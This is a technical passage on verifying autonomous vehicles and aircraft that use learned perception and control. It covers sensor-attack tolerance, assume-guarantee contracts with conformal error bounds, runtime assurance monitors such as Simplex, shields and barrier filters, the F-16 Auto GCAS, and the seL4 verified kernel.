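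Identifying the compromised sensors can also take a lot of computation. If ten of 50 sensors are compromised, there are about ten billion possible sets of ten to check, so an exhaustive search is impractical even though the readings may uniquely determine the true state.

A car doesn't always need an accurate distance to an obstacle. An overestimate can cause a collision, while an underestimate can cause an unnecessary stop. The designer can trade protection against one error for protection against the other by changing which distance reading the car uses.

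| Reading used, out of five | False readings tolerated without a dangerous overestimate | False readings tolerated without a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| smallest | 4 | 0 |
| second-smallest | 3 | 1 |
| median | 2 | 2 |

The smallest reading protects against collision as long as one sensor is honest, but any single liar can stop the car.

All these results assume that the attacker can corrupt only a given number of sensors. Five identical lidars with the same software may all be vulnerable to the same exploit. With learned perception, an attacker can cause several errors at once without tampering with any sensor. If five cameras send their images to copies of one network, a single painted sign can make all five outputs wrong. Cameras, radar and lidar are less likely to fail together, but the designer then has to check which of them can determine the state without the others.

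Ordinary errors count towards the same limit. Suppose each sensor's error bound holds for 99% of readings. If an attacker controls two of five sensors, one error among the other three can push the median outside the bound, which can happen in up to 3% of readings. At ten readings a second, that could be once every three or four seconds, and the attacker only has to keep sending false readings until it happens.

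## Joining measured error rates to a proof

The proofs for the loop and the median of five sensors both assumed a limit on the measurement error. For camera perception, engineers usually have to measure that limit, assume it holds and prove the rest, as they did with the braking car's 2-metre bound. The general method is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

### Splitting the loop at an interface

Take the loop $x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + d(k)$ again, which keeps $|x| \le 1$ as long as $|d| \le 0.1$. Let $x$ be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, and suppose wind pushes it by up to 0.05 metres per step. That leaves 0.05 for perception. The controller's command is −0.3 times the position, which it gets from a camera. If the camera's estimate is wrong by $v$, the command is wrong by $0.3v$, so the requirement is

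$$0.3\,|v| \le 0.05, \qquad\text{or}\qquad |v| \le 0.167 \text{ metres.}$$

The position estimate is the interface. Engineers measure what happens before it (road, light, camera and network) and prove what happens after it.

An assume-guarantee contract specifies what a component must deliver (the guarantee) and under which conditions (the assumption). A run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption doesn't. The lane example needs three contracts.

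| Part | Assumes | Guarantees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | daylight, vehicle within 1 metre of the centre | error of at most 0.167 metres | measurement |
| Wind | the stated route and season | push of at most 0.05 metres per step | weather records |
| Controller and vehicle | start within 1 metre of the centre, and the two guarantees above | vehicle stays within 1 metre of the centre | proof |

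The perception contract can assume what the last contract guarantees because the guarantees are established in order over time. The vehicle starts within the limit, so the first estimate is accurate enough, which keeps the next position within the limit, and so on. The argument would be circular, and would fail, if two guarantees depended on each other at the same instant.

The tolerable error also depends on where the vehicle is. The next position is within the limit whenever

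$$0.9\,|x| + 0.05 + 0.3\,|v| \le 1$$

$|v|$ can be at most 0.167 metres at the limit, 1.67 metres halfway out, and 3.17 metres at the centre. A contract whose bound varies with the state is therefore much easier for the network to meet than one with a single bound.

### One score per run

The proof needs the error to stay within its bound at every step, so the measurement has to cover whole runs. Engineers can score each calibration run $j$ by its largest error,

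$$s_j = \max_t |v_j(t)|$$

and apply conformal prediction to these scores. With 999 runs and a target of 99%, the bound is again the 990th smallest score. If it is no more than 0.167 metres, the next run will satisfy the perception contract from start to finish with probability at least 99%. Errors within a run may be strongly correlated, because only the runs have to be exchangeable.

The alternative is to bound each step separately, but the failure probabilities then add up over the run. If each of 100 steps may exceed its bound 1% of the time, the total is 100%, which leaves no guarantee. To keep the total at 1%, each step may exceed its bound in only one run in 10,000, and a finite conformal bound then needs at least 9,999 calibration runs, compared with 99 when whole runs are scored. For a five-minute drive with ten images a second, separate bounds would need almost 300,000 runs. Adding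 the probabilities is pessimistic, since a network that misreads one image will probably misread the next, but it is the only safe rule if nobody knows how the errors are correlated.

Scoring by the largest error also has a drawback, because a single bad image determines the score of a whole run. Although the invariant has no time limit, the combined guarantee covers only runs no longer than those used for calibration, because the evidence about perception is limited to that length.

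### Combining the probabilities

Suppose the perception contract holds in at least 99% of runs and the wind contract in at least 99.5%. The vehicle is certain to stay in its lane whenever both hold. In the worst case their failures never coincide, so the failure probabilities add up to 1.5%:

$$\Pr(\text{both hold}) \ \ge\ p_1 + p_2 - 1 \ =\ 0.99 + 0.995 - 1 \ =\ 0.985$$

This doesn't assume that the two contracts fail independently. That assumption would be doubtful here, because a storm can push the vehicle and obscure the camera's view at the same time, and it would raise the result only to 98.505%. The guarantee becomes weak when there are many components, since twenty contracts at 99% each guarantee only 80% together.

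Both percentages must refer to the same population of runs. A failure rate per hour can't be added to a failure rate per drive, and a perception figure measured in summer can't be combined with a wind figure measured over the whole year.

### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois use perception contracts, which assign to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of acceptable estimates. A contract must satisfy conformance, meaning that the real perception system's estimates always fall in $M(x)$, and correctness, meaning that the control loop stays safe whichever estimates from $M(x)$ the controller receives. Enlarging $M(x)$ makes conformance easier to meet and correctness harder. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), an early study of this kind of approximation, used a simulated electric car that finds its lane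 with a neural network.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. As it descends, the aircraft must stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes.

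Their algorithm fits $M$ to sampled images and calculates the reachable set under that contract. If part of the set leaves the boxes, the algorithm splits the starting set, drops the lighting conditions with the largest errors and fits a new contract. If the whole set leaves the boxes at some moment, the algorithm reports a counterexample. After 12 rounds, it found a range of lighting conditions for which it could prove correctness. The range excluded a region of nearly normal daylight in which glare from the sun hid the runway points. In dimmer light, the sun at the same angle helped the network.

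All 30 simulated landings in the accepted conditions met the requirement, while eight of ten in the excluded conditions violated it. In a second study, a drone that had to fly through a series of gates succeeded in all 20 simulations in the accepted conditions and failed in 19 of 20 outside them. The method is therefore good at finding an operating domain, which engineers otherwise have to guess.

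It is weaker as a guarantee because Li, Yang and colleagues count conformance per image, while the safety theorem requires every estimate in a run to conform. Their target was 90% of images for the landing system, where they measured 92.4%, and only 70% for the drone. In the 30 landings, about 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, an average of 14 per landing. All the landings were still safe, but 30 successes alone show only that the failure rate is below about 15%, with 99% confidence. Scoring whole runs would fix the mismatch, but $M(x)$ would have to grow, and the correctness proof might then fail.

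Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a contract in reverse to work out which true states could have produced each estimate. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of these states. For example, if a car estimates a gap of 40 metres and the contract allows an error of 2 metres, the car behaves as if the gap were 38. The researchers tested this on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended in a safety violation. The correction prevented the violation in 33 and lengthened the corrected drives by 2.8% on average. They had learned the contract from data, and they link the other 12 violations to errors it didn't fully cover, so conformance was the weak point here too.

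### Error bounds that vary with the state

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, score whole runs and let the error bound depend on the state. They divide the state space into regions and score each run by its largest perception error in each region. They then add up failure probabilities over a few regions instead of over every time step. A reachability tool, Verisig, calculates where the system can go if the error stays within the bound for the system's current region.

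Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, extended the method to regions in several dimensions and tested it on two systems. One was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must gain momentum on one hill to climb another. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images over 90 steps. The researchers used 500 simulated runs to choose the regions and another 1,500 to calibrate the bounds, with a permitted failure probability of 5%. Seven regions with equal shares of the 5% require only 139 calibration runs, while a separate bound at each step would have required at least 1,799, more than they had.

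The other system was a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using 21 lidar readings. For comparison, Geng and colleagues used an existing conformal method that also covers whole runs but varies the bound with time. For each method, the table shows the result with the smallest reachable sets.

| System | Bound varies with | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Hours of computation |
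|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | position, 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 |
| Mountain car | time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 |
| Racing car | position, 9 regions | 2.46 m² | 97.5% | 213 |
| Racing car | time | 2.47 m² | 94.6% | 196 |

On the mountain car, the sets were 21% smaller but took five times as long to compute. With only two regions, they were larger than with any of the time-based bounds. With bounds that varied with position, the racing car stayed at least 21 centimetres from the walls with probability at least 95%, compared with 20 centimetres for the best time-based bounds. So the benefit depends on how closely the errors follow position and how well the regions fit that pattern.

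### Machine-checked assurance cases

A real safety argument combines more kinds of evidence than one error bound and one proof. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that keeps track of this evidence. Engineers describe the environment in Scenic, a language for specifying random scenes, and write a contract for each component. They support each contract with simulation, a proof checked in Lean, or an explicit assumption. ScenicProver then combines the contracts and produces an assurance case, a structured argument that shows which evidence supports which claim.

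The tool combines probabilities with the $p_1 + p_2 - 1$ rule, but it multiplies the confidence levels of test results, which is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Adding the error probabilities (one minus each confidence level) would avoid this assumption and give only slightly lower confidence. For two results with 99.9% confidence each, adding gives a combined confidence of 99.8%, compared with 99.8001% from multiplying.

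The main example is an emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 metres from the one in front. It uses the median of the distances measured by a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. Vin and colleagues assume that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. If both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too. A Lean proof covers this case, which makes up 35% of the scenes, and ScenicProver simulates only the other 65%.

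After eight hours of simulation, the lower limit for accurate perception was 95.59%. Combined with an assumed 99% for the brakes, this gave 94.59% for the whole system. The comparison method reached 91.55%, which ScenicProver passed within 15 minutes. Vin and colleagues describe the comparison as a test of the whole system, but their logs show that it tested the perception system in all scenes, found a lower limit of 92.55%, and combined this with the same assumption about the brakes. A test of the whole system would count how often the car came too close. A distance error of more than 0.1 metres doesn't necessarily cause that, so such a test might have given a higher figure than either method.

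A more serious discrepancy in the logs is that perception failed in 6.1% of scenes in the comparison but only 3.6% in the combined analysis. With more than 3,500 valid scenes in each, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If perception never fails in the scenes covered by the proof, skipping their simulation should make the estimate more precise without changing the underlying failure rate. The simulated radar or laser may sometimes have been less accurate than assumed. In that case the assumption is false even in the simulator, and the 94.59% is unsupported.

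In the second example, a simulated drone has to fly along a wall in wind without coming within a metre of the wall or the floor. Testing the whole system for eight hours produced 1,752 flights without a failure, which shows a success rate of at least 99.61% with 99.9% confidence. ScenicProver proved the requirement for 53% of the scenes, under assumptions about the position sensors and the drone's response to commands. In the same time, it simulated 1,738 flights in the remaining scenes, also without a failure, and raised the lower bound on the overall success rate to 99.81%. The upper bound on the failure rate roughly halved because only about half the scenes needed testing.

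Neither example contains a neural network. The braking system's camera reading, for instance, is modeled as the true distance plus a small random error. The examples therefore test how ScenicProver combines evidence but provide no evidence about learned perception. They do suggest that proofs may become easier to obtain. Writing the braking proofs by hand took significant time, whereas the AI programming assistant Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. A mistake by the assistant can't produce a false theorem, because ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks the proofs. However, the engineers may still have written the wrong contract.

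### Whether the proof is worth adding

The combined result is still statistical, so a guarantee of 98.5% permits three failures in 200 runs. The racing car's guarantee used 1,000 runs for calibration and permits a failure rate of 5%. An engineer with 1,000 complete runs of the same car and controller, under the same conditions, could instead count the crashes. If there were none, the rule for failure-free tests would limit the crash rate to 0.46% with 99% confidence, which is a stronger bound.

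The proof covers conditions that the runs didn't include. A thousand runs on calm days provide little evidence about gusts, but the lane proof covers every pattern of gusts up to 0.05 metres per step, as long as the wind doesn't change the camera's errors. It also sets the accuracy a camera needs, so engineers can use recorded images to reject a bad replacement before anyone drives with it. Direct testing is the better choice when complete runs are cheap and resemble real use, but the proof is worth the effort when runs are expensive or dangerous, or when conditions vary in ways that a model describes well.

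### When the calibration data no longer match

Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes sense only while the sampling distribution stays the same. If the calibration runs contained no fog, engineers can exclude fog in the contract's assumptions, but the vehicle must then recognize fog and respond safely.

Geng and colleagues trained the network for the mountain car on sharp images and used blurred ones in both the calibration runs and the test runs. They present this as a test under distribution shift because the training images were different. The experiment shows that calibration can correct for a mismatch in training, but not that the guarantee holds if the distribution changes after calibration.

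A new controller can cause a mismatch even if the weather stays the same, because the vehicle then visits different positions. Geng and colleagues therefore require all calibration runs to use the final controller. This limits the advantage Vin and colleagues claim for contracts, that engineers need to retest only the components they change. The claim holds for a contract proved for every state, but an error rate measured along the old controller's routes may no longer apply.

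### An attacker at the interface

An attacker can use the lane contract to work out how large an error to aim for. If the attacker makes the camera's estimate wrong by a constant 0.5 metres, $d$ is 0.15 even without wind, and a vehicle that starts at the centre drifts past the 1-metre limit after 11 steps, or about a second at ten images per second. The 99% figure comes from runs without an attacker, so it doesn't cover this attack.

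The proof about the controller still holds, since it covers every sequence of errors up to 0.167 metres, including one that an attacker picks. Engineers only need better evidence for the perception contract. For example, if a verifier shows that the permitted alterations move the estimate by at most 0.06 metres, the ordinary error may be up to 0.107 metres. Redundant sensors are another option.

However, the 0.107-metre limit has to hold at every position an attacker can reach, and calibrating the ordinary error on runs without an attacker doesn't establish that. By repeating small errors that the contract permits, an attacker can steer the vehicle to the edge of its lane, where the calibration runs seldom went and the network may be less accurate.

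## Enforcing safety while the system runs

The guarantees described so far need evidence about the learned component, either a proof or a measured error rate. Runtime assurance removes this need for a learned controller. A monitor checks each command before it reaches the brakes or the steering, and a simpler, trusted controller (the fallback) takes over if the command could make a safety violation unavoidable. The proof covers only the monitor, the fallback and the vehicle, so the learned controller can be any program, and engineers can retrain it without redoing the proof. Learned perception still needs evidence, because the monitor depends on it to know the vehicle's state.

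### When the fallback must take over

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs $20^2/(2\times5) = 40$ metres to stop, so it seems safe to leave the learned controller in charge until the obstacle is 40 metres away.

That is too late, because the monitor makes a decision only once every 0.1 seconds. If it accepts a command now, the fallback can't act until the next decision. The monitor must therefore ask whether the fallback could still stop the car after one more period under the worst command the learned controller might give. Let $v$ be the speed, $\tau$ the period, $a$ the strongest possible acceleration and $b$ the fallback's braking. After one period the car has travelled $v\tau + \tfrac12 a\tau^2$ and its speed is $v + a\tau$. The learned controller may keep control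 only if the distance $d$ satisfies

$$d \ \ge\ v\tau + \tfrac12 a\tau^2 + \frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

If the controller can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the right-hand side is 2 + 0.01 + 40.80, or about 42.8 metres. With a 40-metre threshold, the monitor might accept a command at 40.01 metres. A tenth of a second later, the car would be 38 metres away and travelling at 20.2 metres per second, and even under full braking it would hit the obstacle at about 5 metres per second.

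A monitor that can read the command in advance may use the actual acceleration instead of the worst-case one. It can then accept a command to hold speed at distances as short as 42 metres, and a command to brake fully at distances as short as 40 metres.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this arrangement of two controllers, a monitor and a switch the Simplex architecture. Its safety proof needs two sets of states. The safe set $S$ contains every state that meets the safety requirement now. The recoverable set $K$ is a subset of $S$ that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't crashed, so it is in $S$, but no controller can prevent the crash, so it isn't in $K$.

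Let $F(x,u)$ be the state one period after command $u$ in state $x$. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the whole switch as one formula, which in this notation is

$$u_{\text{applied}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{learned}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{learned}}) \in K\\ u_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the system starts in $K$, it stays there, because the monitor accepts only commands that lead to a state in $K$, and the fallback keeps the system in $K$ by the definition of $K$. For the car, $K$ contains the states with $d \ge v^2/(2b)$, and applying this formula to the worst command gives the 42.8 metres.

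For complicated vehicles, nobody can calculate a large $K$ in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted next state. It accepts the learned command only if the simulated run stays in $S$ and ends in a small set known to be invariant, such as the states in which a car is parked or an aircraft is circling in clear airspace. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the fallback itself then needs no proof. If the fallback fails to find a new safe run, the vehicle follows the last one that passed the check.

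The simulation is only as accurate as its model, and its errors grow with the length of the run. It also checks only selected moments, so it can miss a violation between them. To account for gusts or other disturbances, the monitor has to enclose all possible runs instead of simulating one, and the tightest methods for this are usually too slow to use on board.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) therefore does the slow calculations at design time. It first proves that a fallback stabilizes the system from a small core of states, then uses reachability analysis to add surrounding states that lead into the core. It repeats this for different ranges of operating conditions and stores the results. At runtime, the monitor assembles the recoverable set for the current conditions from these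 results, and it can also switch between several fallbacks.

In tests on a path-following robot whose learned controller imitated demonstrations, the method took 0.028 milliseconds on average to make a decision and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than 10% of the control period. The longest time matters most because a late decision offers no protection, but the experiments don't prove that a decision will never take longer than 4.13 milliseconds.

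### Shields computed from a model

If the system has a finite number of states and actions, a program can calculate $K$ exactly. It starts with all the safe states and removes every state in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state. It repeats this until no such states are left. A shield then permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in $K$.

As an example, a car moves along a row of cells. At each step it changes its speed by at most one cell per step, then moves forward at the new speed. A car with speed 2 and no free cells ahead will crash even if it slows down, so the program removes that state in the first round. A car with speed 3 and two free cells can avoid an immediate crash by slowing down, but this leads to the state just removed, so the program removes this state in the second round. After all the rounds, a car with speed $v$ needs at least $v(v-1)/2$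 free cells. If a car has speed 2 and two free cells, the shield rejects holding that speed, even though the crash would come only one step later.

If other vehicles can move, a shield may permit only actions that are safe whatever those vehicles do. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so designers use shields mostly for coarse decisions, such as whether to enter a junction. The proof holds on the road only if the model includes every movement the real vehicles can make.

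Shields are popular in reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, because they can protect the machine during training as well. The alternative is to penalise unsafe behaviour, but Hobbs and colleagues note that such penalties are hard to weigh against rewards for the task and don't guarantee safety in operation. A controller trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid what the shield blocks, so removing the shield afterwards may be unsafe.

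### Barrier-function filters

A Simplex switch can take the car from acceleration to full braking in one step. A barrier-function filter instead changes the learned command as little as possible. Engineers describe the recoverable set by a function $h$ that is zero or positive inside it and negative outside, the opposite sign convention from the barrier function $B$ used for invariants. At each moment, the filter applies the command closest to the learned one among those that satisfy

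$$\dot h(x,u) \ \ge\ -\gamma\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under command $u$, and $\gamma$ is a positive number chosen by the designer. Deep inside the set, $h$ may fall quickly. At the boundary, where $h=0$, it may not fall at all, so the system can't cross. There is a second condition, which is easier to overlook: in every state with $h \ge 0$, the actuators must be able to deliver at least one command that satisfies the inequality.

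For the car, $h = d - v^2/(2b)$ is the distance left over after an emergency stop. Its rate of change is $-v - vu/b$, so the filter permits accelerations up to

$$u \ \le\ b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

Full braking satisfies this whenever $h \ge 0$, so the second condition holds. With $\gamma$ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the filter starts to limit a controller that commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared when the obstacle is 68 metres away. At 60 metres it allows no acceleration, and at 50 metres it requires braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. With $\gamma = 10$ it first intervenes at 42.8 metres, like the Simplex monitor. The simpler choice $h = d$ doesn't work, because the distance changes at the rate $-v$ whatever the command is, so the inequality doesn't depend on the command.

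The inequality assumes continuous control, but a computer holds each command for a whole period. At 42.8 metres, the filter with $\gamma = 10$ still permits an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. If the car accelerates at this rate for 0.1 seconds, the remaining distance is about 1.4 centimetres less than it needs to stop. Engineers therefore have to add a margin or prove that the condition holds throughout each period.

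Published accounts differ on whether these filters avoid chatter, meaning rapid changes in the command. Hobbs and colleagues write that the filters' smooth output eliminates chatter, while Jäger and colleagues list it as a weakness. In the car example, chatter seems to depend heavily on $\gamma$. At 20 metres per second, a one-metre jump in the measured distance changes the permitted acceleration by 0.25 metres per second squared if $\gamma = 1$, but by 2.5 if $\gamma = 10$.

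A barrier filter's calculation is quick when the command enters the equations of motion linearly. Otherwise, it may not finish within a predictable time. Conflicting constraints can also leave it without a solution, so the filter needs a fallback too. Gradually blending the learned and fallback commands is not a safe substitute for switching to the fallback, because if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average steers straight into it.

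### Monitors with calibrated uncertainty

These methods all need a model of how the vehicle moves. A predictive monitor can learn one from recorded runs. GenQPM, by Cairoli and colleagues, uses a diffusion model, a generative neural network that turns random noise into possible future trajectories from the current state. GenQPM groups these trajectories by manoeuvre and calculates a signal temporal logic score for each trajectory. The provisional range for each manoeuvre runs from a low quantile of its scores to a high one.

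Conformal prediction then corrects that range. For each calibration run, the method measures how far the true score fell outside or inside the predicted range, counting distances inside as negative. The appropriate quantile of these distances becomes the correction. If the provisional range for a manoeuvre is 1 to 6 metres of clearance and the correction is 1.5, the final range is −0.5 to 7.5, so the monitor should warn of a possible violation. A negative correction narrows the range. In four case studies, the ranges were substantially tighter than those of monitors that ignored the manoeuvre. Engineers can also change the safety requirement without retraining the diffusion model, whereas an earlier method had to retrain its predictor.

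Such a monitor is useful as an early warning that lets the vehicle slow down gently, but it can't replace the hard switching rule, which remains as a backup. The monitor predicts what the current controller will probably do, whereas the rule depends on whether the fallback can still recover. The coverage guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but each intervention changes what happens next.

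### Evidence from flight

The best-documented example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, which entered service in 2014. It repeatedly predicts the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at 5g, and compares this path with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre.

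Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers also had to prevent unnecessary interventions. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery wouldn't disturb an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

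The requirements rank doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a supporting subsystem has failed. It is effective, but it doesn't guarantee that the aircraft never hits the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues give the collision-avoidance system's reliability as 98% without defining the figure. If it means that the system prevents 98 of every 100 collisions, the system cuts collisions by a factor of 50. At that rate, a learned controller protected by such a system could cause no more than one emergency in 20 million flight hours if it is to meet aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion. No test programme could confirm that. The fallback must therefore be far more reliable than 98% for the controller to need no evidence of its own.

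The F-16 system protects against mistakes by human pilots. DARPA reported in 2024 that learned controllers had flown the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing autonomy, on 21 test flights, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. It also reported that the safety pilots on board never had to switch the controllers off during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the controllers, but it means the dogfights didn't test the fallback of switching them off. Even 21 flights without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 20% per flight, with 99% confidence.

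### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM International has standardized this architecture as F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), applied only to drones and offered guidance on what evidence to give the aviation authority. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) extended the standard to aircraft in general. The 2021 edition lists the components of a runtime assurance system and sets requirements for determining the safe boundaries and how much the system covers. The monitor, switch and fallback must meet the design assurance level that a safety assessment assigns to them.

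By contrast, developers may build the learned function without following traditional aerospace standards. The standard moves the burden of proof to simpler components but doesn't reduce it. If a monitor failure could destroy the aircraft, the safety assessment should require correspondingly strict evidence for the monitor.

Runtime assurance also adds components that can fail or come under attack. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it if a simple controller can do the whole job, or if the system isn't critical to safety or to the mission.

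### How enforcement fails

The monitor may receive a false state. If an attacker makes an obstacle seem farther away than it is, the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge for too long. The log then shows a comfortable margin right up to the crash, so engineers should look for disagreements between sensors and for physically impossible jumps. *Science of Safe AI* notes that a running system has no ground truth to compare its readings with.

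One remedy is to add the largest possible distance error to the threshold, as in the earlier braking rule. Errors in speed matter even more, since a reading 1 metre per second too low moves the threshold about 4 metres closer to the obstacle. The monitor should also have its own sensors, so that one painted sign can't mislead both it and the learned controller, and engineers must protect its software from tampering. Zheng and colleagues want perception to report "unknown" when its uncertainty is too high, which the monitor can treat as a reason to slow down. Auto GCAS instead stays inactive after a subsystem failure, because false attitude data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. That is sensible with a pilot on board, but in a driverless car an inactive monitor would leave the learned controller unsupervised.

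Safety enforcement can also fail because no safe fallback exists, for example when a wet road halves the car's braking to 2.5 metres per second squared. This failure shows up as a negative $h$ or a filter that finds no permitted command. The remedy is to prove the fallback safe on the worst permitted road and restrict operation accordingly. If the car can see only 42.8 metres ahead on the wet road, it has to stay below about 14 metres per second.

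Safety limits can also conflict, for instance when an aircraft can avoid the ground only by crossing into forbidden airspace. One design described by Hobbs and colleagues handles the most critical danger first, which may break the other limit. A planner that handles both limits at once may be able to satisfy both, but it costs more to develop.

Switching can also be too frequent. Suppose the car must not exceed 20 metres per second, but the learned controller always accelerates. Each time the next command would break the limit, the fallback brakes for one period and then returns control. The car brakes almost three times a second, which wears the brakes and makes passengers uncomfortable. If the fallback keeps control until the speed has dropped to 18 metres per second, it intervenes only once every 1.4 seconds. A barrier filter could avoid the braking by reducing the acceleration to zero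 as the car approaches the limit. With several fallbacks, rapid switching can make the system unstable even if each fallback is stable, so designers may require each one to stay in control for a minimum time.

Finally, the car may stay safe but never finish its task. Suppose it stops in front of a fallen tree, the learned controller keeps commanding it to drive on, and the monitor keeps blocking the command. In this deadlock, the fallback is in control nearly all the time while the distance to the destination stays the same. The safety proof still holds, so the claim needs a separate requirement that the car eventually arrives or asks for help. A fallback that can only brake can't meet this requirement. It must also be able to do something else, such as reverse and take another road, or hand over to a simpler controller that can complete the journey more slowly. Shields that restrict a network-defence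 agent's actions can cause the same deadlock.

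## Proving the ordinary software around the learned component

The proof that a fallback can always stop the car assumes that the car's computer runs the monitor and the fallback as their programmers wrote them. An attacker who controls the operating system's kernel, the part with full control over the hardware, can make this false by changing anything in memory. The attacker can replace the network's weights, delete the monitor, or send the engine commands that the monitor has rejected. The earlier proofs would still be correct, but they would no longer apply to the software running on the car.

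In Linux and similar systems, most device drivers run inside the kernel, so one bug in a camera or USB driver may let an attacker take over the whole computer.

### What a proof about code covers

Programmers can also make mistakes when they implement a correct safety rule. Suppose the monitor measures speed in centimetres per second and stores its square in a 16-bit variable, which holds whole numbers up to 65,535. At 20 metres per second the square is 4,000,000, but the variable wraps round and stores 2,304. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the monitor calculates a stopping distance of about 2 centimetres instead of 40 metres.

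A proof about code compares the program with a specification, which is a mathematical description of what it should do. The strongest common property is functional correctness, meaning that the specification permits everything the program can do:

$$\text{for every starting state } s:\quad \text{Runs}(\text{code}, s) \subseteq \text{Runs}(\text{specification}, s)$$

The monitor's specification would state the stopping-distance formula in exact arithmetic, with an allowance for rounding. The proof would fail because the squared speed overflows at 2.56 metres per second and above, which makes the code wrong at those speeds.

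Engineers write these proofs in a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step. The best-known ones are Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. A small core of the program checks the proof, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. For the result to hold on the real machine, some things that the proof doesn't establish must also be right. Together, these are called the trusted base.

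### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to a few basic services such as protecting memory and passing messages between programs. Drivers and other services run outside it as ordinary programs, each in its own partition, so a bug in one needn't expose the rest. A kernel this small is feasible to verify. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where seL4 originated, gave its size as 8,830 lines of C. The original proof still took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

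In 2009, seL4's developers proved functional correctness, which means that the C code behaves as its specification says. According to seL4's documentation, they later extended the proof to the compiled program, so users needn't trust the compiler, and showed that the specification implies security properties. These include integrity, which means that a program can't change data without permission, and confidentiality, which means that it can't read secrets through the channels included in the model. The proofs also rule out buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences and several other common kinds of bug. However, the developers warn that not every property is available on every platform and configuration, so engineers need to check which proofs apply to their own processor.

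seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states the project's assumptions, and the list is a good model for other certificates. The table gives the main assumptions, with examples of how each could fail in a car.

| Assumption | What it covers | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code is correct | about 340 lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel | a mistake there lets a program out of its partition |
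| The kernel starts correctly | about 1,200 lines of boot code | the kernel begins in a state the proof doesn't cover |
| Hardware works as modelled | processor, caches and memory protection | a faulty or tampered chip, or radiation that flips a bit |
| Devices don't misuse direct memory access | any device that writes to memory without going through the processor | a badly programmed device overwrites the kernel |
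| The model includes every information channel | needed only for confidentiality | a program infers a secret from how long an operation takes |

Direct memory access matters especially for learned components, because the graphics processors that run neural networks normally use it, as do many cameras and network cards. The developers say that the kernel's proof still applies only if the drivers for such devices are also verified. A car maker who runs a large, unverified graphics driver on a verified kernel may therefore lose the guarantee.

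The timing assumption is known to be false. Sison (2026), who works on removing it, explains that a proof against timing leaks depends entirely on a new hardware-software contract specifying what the processor must guarantee. He also describes a gap between the existing proof and seL4's manual, which would lead programmers to expect behaviour that nobody has fully proved yet.

### DARPA's helicopter trials

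DARPA tested this approach against human attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The programme used a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

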